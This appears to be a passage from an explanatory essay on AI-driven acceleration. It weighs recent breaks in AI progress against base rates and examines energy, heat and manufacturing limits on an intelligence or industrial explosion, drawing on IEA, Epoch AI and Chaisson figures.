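AI Impacts' study of past technologies offers a base rate for jumps like these. It found jumps of more than ten years' progress in 20 of 38 trends. Ten events produced clear jumps of more than a century's progress, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. An average trend had about one jump of that size per thousand years, but this rate is probably too high because of how the group chose the trends.

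| Series | Earlier rate | Latest reading | Lead over the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index | 14 points a year | 6 points above the trend line | 5 months |
| Anthropic's version of the index | Its pace before October 2025 | 1.9 times that pace for a year | 11 months |
| The 100 most-discussed open problems | Fewer than one solved a year | 32 in six months | More than 33 years |
| World output | About 3% a year | About 3% a year | None |

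Only mathematics passes the ten-year threshold. But the method is poorly suited to a field that was already progressing quickly. A ten-year jump on the Epoch index would be 140 points, nearly twice the gap between LLaMA-7B, a small model from early 2023, and Fable 5.2.

### What a break in one series implies for the others

A huge jump on one measure may not appear on a closely related one. For nuclear weapons, AI Impacts found a jump in energy per weight but no clear jump in energy per dollar. Similarly, the break in mathematics may not extend far beyond fields where a computer can check the answer. Understanding AI suggests that models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems might still struggle to plan a wedding. It also suggests that the same ability could help improve AI, since much of that work is mathematical optimisation.

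The lack of change in world output is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because Anthropic used its best models internally before selling them, and most businesses haven't adopted even the older ones. A twofold speed-up in AI research also doesn't imply that the economy is about to accelerate. These results don't directly test Modis's forecast that the next milestone will come around 2050, since he could count them all as part of the present one.

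Faster research should raise the scores of public models within months, unless companies stop releasing their best systems. If the Epoch index rises by 14 points a year from its present record, it will reach 188 in November 2027, or about 202 if every leading company is now progressing twice as fast.

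## Whether energy and physical limits would stop an explosion

AI research may already be speeding up, but AI runs on electricity, and the world's electricity supply grows by only a few per cent a year. If better AI always needed proportionally more power, it could not improve much faster than people built power stations. So far AI has improved much faster than that, partly because it used very little electricity at first and partly because a joule now powers far more computing than it used to.

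### How much electricity AI uses

The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That is an average of 55 gigawatts (GW), or about 0.3% of total human energy use of roughly 20,000 GW. The figure includes data centres that host websites and store photos. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of AI data centres alone at about 30 GW in late 2025, similar to the peak demand of New York State.

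The IEA projected in November 2026 that data centres would use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Doubling in five years means growth of 15% a year, slightly slower than the 17% growth in 2025. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the IEA moderated its outlook because memory chips, advanced chip packaging and power equipment are scarce.

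Extending current trends gives a much higher figure. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, writes that AI data centres in the United States could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade. If they drew that much power continuously, they would use 876 TWh a year, nearly as much as the IEA expects for all data centres worldwide.

Computing is growing far faster than the energy supply. The computing used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (Epoch AI, 2026). World electricity demand rose by 3% in 2025 (Infobae, *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década*, 2026). Electricity demand has grown twice as fast as total energy demand since 2019 (Hindustan Times, *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*, 2026), which suggests that total energy use grows by about 1.5% a year.

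| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train a leading model | 5-fold | 5 months |
| Computing power of the largest AI data centre | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Power capacity of the largest AI data centre | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| Electricity use of AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 50% | 1.7 years |
| Electricity use of all data centres, 2025 | 17% | 4.4 years |
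| World electricity use, 2025 | 3% | 23 years |
| World energy use | about 1.5% | about 47 years |

These rates can't all continue for long. If AI data centres doubled their power every year from 30 GW, after about seven years they would need as much electricity as the whole world used in 2025. Before then, either AI's demand for power must grow more slowly or people must build power stations much faster.

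### More computing from each joule

The computing that goes into training a model is the product of three things:

computing = power × operations per joule × training time

Epoch AI estimates that the power used in the largest training runs has grown 2.2-fold a year, while the best AI chips have performed about 40% more operations per joule each year. Training runs have also become 26–50% longer each year. If we assume 40% for run length, the three factors multiply to 4.3-fold growth a year in training computation (2.2 × 1.4 × 1.4), which agrees with Epoch's estimate of four- to fivefold.

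By this breakdown, extra power has recently contributed more than better chips have. Longer training can't contribute much more, since many runs already last over 100 days and companies want results quickly. Epoch expects the largest runs to draw 4–16 GW by 2030, up from a little over 0.1 GW when it made the forecast.

Over longer periods, efficiency matters much more. ENIAC performed 5,000 additions a second on 50 kilowatts, or one addition for every 10 joules. The H100 chip of 2022 performs up to 1.4 trillion operations per joule, according to figures in Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. That is a 14-trillion-fold improvement, or a doubling about every 21 months for three-quarters of a century.

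Software adds to the gains from chips. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Since chips improve only about 1.4-fold a year, most of that must come from better programs, smaller models and fuller use of the hardware. Total electricity use still rises, because more people use AI and they use it for more demanding tasks. Generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question.

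### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit must release at least

E = k·T·ln 2

of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At a room temperature of 300 K, this comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

An H100 uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation, which is 250 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. But an operation on two 16-bit numbers passes through many logic gates and erases many bits. If it erases 1,000 bits, the chip uses about 250,000 times the minimum. If a better design erased only 16, the H100 would be using about 16 million times that design's minimum.

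If efficiency doubled every two years, chips would take 36 years to close the smaller gap and 48 to close the larger one. They will probably stop short, because a switch that used only the minimum energy would often flip by accident, and a reliable one needs perhaps tens of times that much.

The limit applies only to erasing information, so a "reversible" computer, which never erases anything, could in principle avoid it. Nobody has yet built one that can compete with ordinary chips. Cooling a computer also lowers the limit, but on Earth the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the computer saved.

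### Waste heat and the ceiling on Earth

Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts (TW) of sunlight, about 6,000 times the roughly 20 TW of energy that people use. Human energy use would have to double between 12 and 13 times to match that, which would take about 440 years at 2% growth a year.

Heat would cause serious trouble much earlier. Chaisson (2013) makes this argument in *Future Evolution*, as he did in 2008 in the geophysics journal *Eos*. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, however efficiently they use it, so energy from coal, oil, gas or nuclear reactors warms the planet even without greenhouse gas emissions.

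His calculation uses the fact that a warm body radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Earth's surface averages 288 K, and warming it by 3°C to 291 K multiplies the energy it radiates by (291/288)^4, or 1.04. Extra heat equal to 4% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, about 4,800 TW, would therefore cause 3°C of warming. At 2% growth a year, energy use would rise from 19 TW to that level in eight doublings, or about 280 years.

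The real limit is probably lower, because warming has side effects that cause more warming. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre, or about 2,000 TW over the whole Earth, and climate scientists' best estimate is that this eventually warms the surface by about 3°C. By that comparison, energy use could grow only about 100-fold before causing the same warming.

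| Limit | Power (TW) | Doublings from 20 TW | Time at 2% a year | Time at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C of warming, with side effects | 2,000 | 6.6 | 230 years | 7 years |
| 3°C of warming, Chaisson's estimate | 4,800 | 7.9 | 280 years | 8 years |
| All the sunlight Earth absorbs | 120,000 | 12.6 | 440 years | 13 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10^14 | 44 | 1,550 years | 44 years |

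Chaisson proposes collecting solar power on the ground, along with wind and wave power, because this energy would have warmed the Earth anyway. Sunlight collected in space and beamed down would add heat, as fuels do. But ground-based panels that are 20% efficient would have to cover roughly a fifth of the world's land to supply 1,000 TW, which is 50 times what people use now.

### A software explosion needs few new power stations

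Energy would do little to limit a software-only explosion, since better programs can run on existing chips without extra power. If AI data centres stayed at 30 GW while their software became 1,000 times more efficient, they would do work that would take 30,000 GW with the old software, or one and a half times humanity's total energy use. A lack of computing power for experiments could still stall such an explosion.

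### How fast could factories double?

In an industrial explosion, automated mines, factories and power stations would produce more mines, factories and power stations. The speed of growth would depend on how long equipment takes to make its own replacement.

Suppose a solar panel generates in one year the energy it took to make, and its owner uses all of that energy to make more panels. The energy supply would double about every 8 months if new panels were ready at once, or about every 15 months if each batch took a year to build and install. Growth would be slower still if some of the energy went to other uses, or if silicon, copper or labour ran short.

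Forethought also estimated how fast industry could grow. It expects a first stage in which AI directs human workers and physical output rises about tenfold within a few years. Robot factories using present-day technology might then copy themselves about once a year, and microscopic machines might eventually do so in days or weeks. The one-year figure is very uncertain because nobody has built a factory that can make all its own parts. The estimate for microscopic machines depends heavily on a comparison with living things, which copy themselves that fast.

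Some parts of the AI industry already grow at this speed. Asianet Newsable reports that the capacity of 93 purpose-built AI data centres tracked by the IEA rose tenfold in two years, to 17 GW in September 2026, doubling about every seven months. But the chips, cables and turbines for these sites come from a much larger economy, which can supply a small customer that doubles quickly. As AI's share of that economy grows, its suppliers have to double their output too.

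World energy supply is growing far more slowly than that pace. Infobae quotes the head of the IEA, Fatih Birol, as expecting 12,000 GW of new generating capacity over the next ten years, compared with 5,000 GW in the last ten. Doubling world energy use in one year would take about 20,000 GW. That is about 17 times what is expected to be built each year, even if every new plant ran at full power all year, which solar panels can't do.

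### Would the limits come soon enough?

LePoire thinks growth will follow an S-curve, partly because of limits on energy and materials. In his account, early societies lived on renewable flows of energy, such as food and wood. The Industrial Revolution replaced these with a fixed stock of fossil fuel, and growth based on it has to end when it runs out. He expects the return to renewable energy to slow the rise in complexity as well.

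The first half of this argument is sound, but the second half doesn't follow from it. Sunlight is also a renewable flow, and it is thousands of times larger than present energy use. Returning to sunlight could slow growth for a few decades if panels, batteries and grids were expensive to build, but it wouldn't keep energy use near today's level.

Shortages over the next few years are a more serious obstacle. More than 2,500 GW of power plants, storage and large users are waiting for grid connections, according to Infobae. The IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027, and finds that gas turbines are scarce too. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

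Ostrovsky replies that the power supply will probably grow to meet demand, because energy costs little compared with chips. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.75 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $1,500 a year. Over four years, doubling the price of electricity would raise the total cost by only about 17%, so the owner can afford to outbid most other users. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days.

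This argument is good for the next few gigawatts but weaker for the next few thousand, because willingness to pay doesn't immediately produce more turbines, transformers or grid connections. Such shortages could delay an industrial explosion by years. They would do much less to stop a software explosion, and the AI systems it produced might then find ways to build the missing equipment faster.

The physical limits are too far away to prevent a large break in the growth of the world economy. Even the lower heat limit leaves room for a 100-fold rise in energy use. If output rose only in proportion to energy, that would equal about 155 years of growth at today's 3% a year. Factories that doubled every year would reach that limit in seven years and would then have to slow down, switch to energy sources that add no heat or move into space. Growth would still follow LePoire's S-curve, but its steep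 part would bring more growth in seven years than the world has seen since the Industrial Revolution began.
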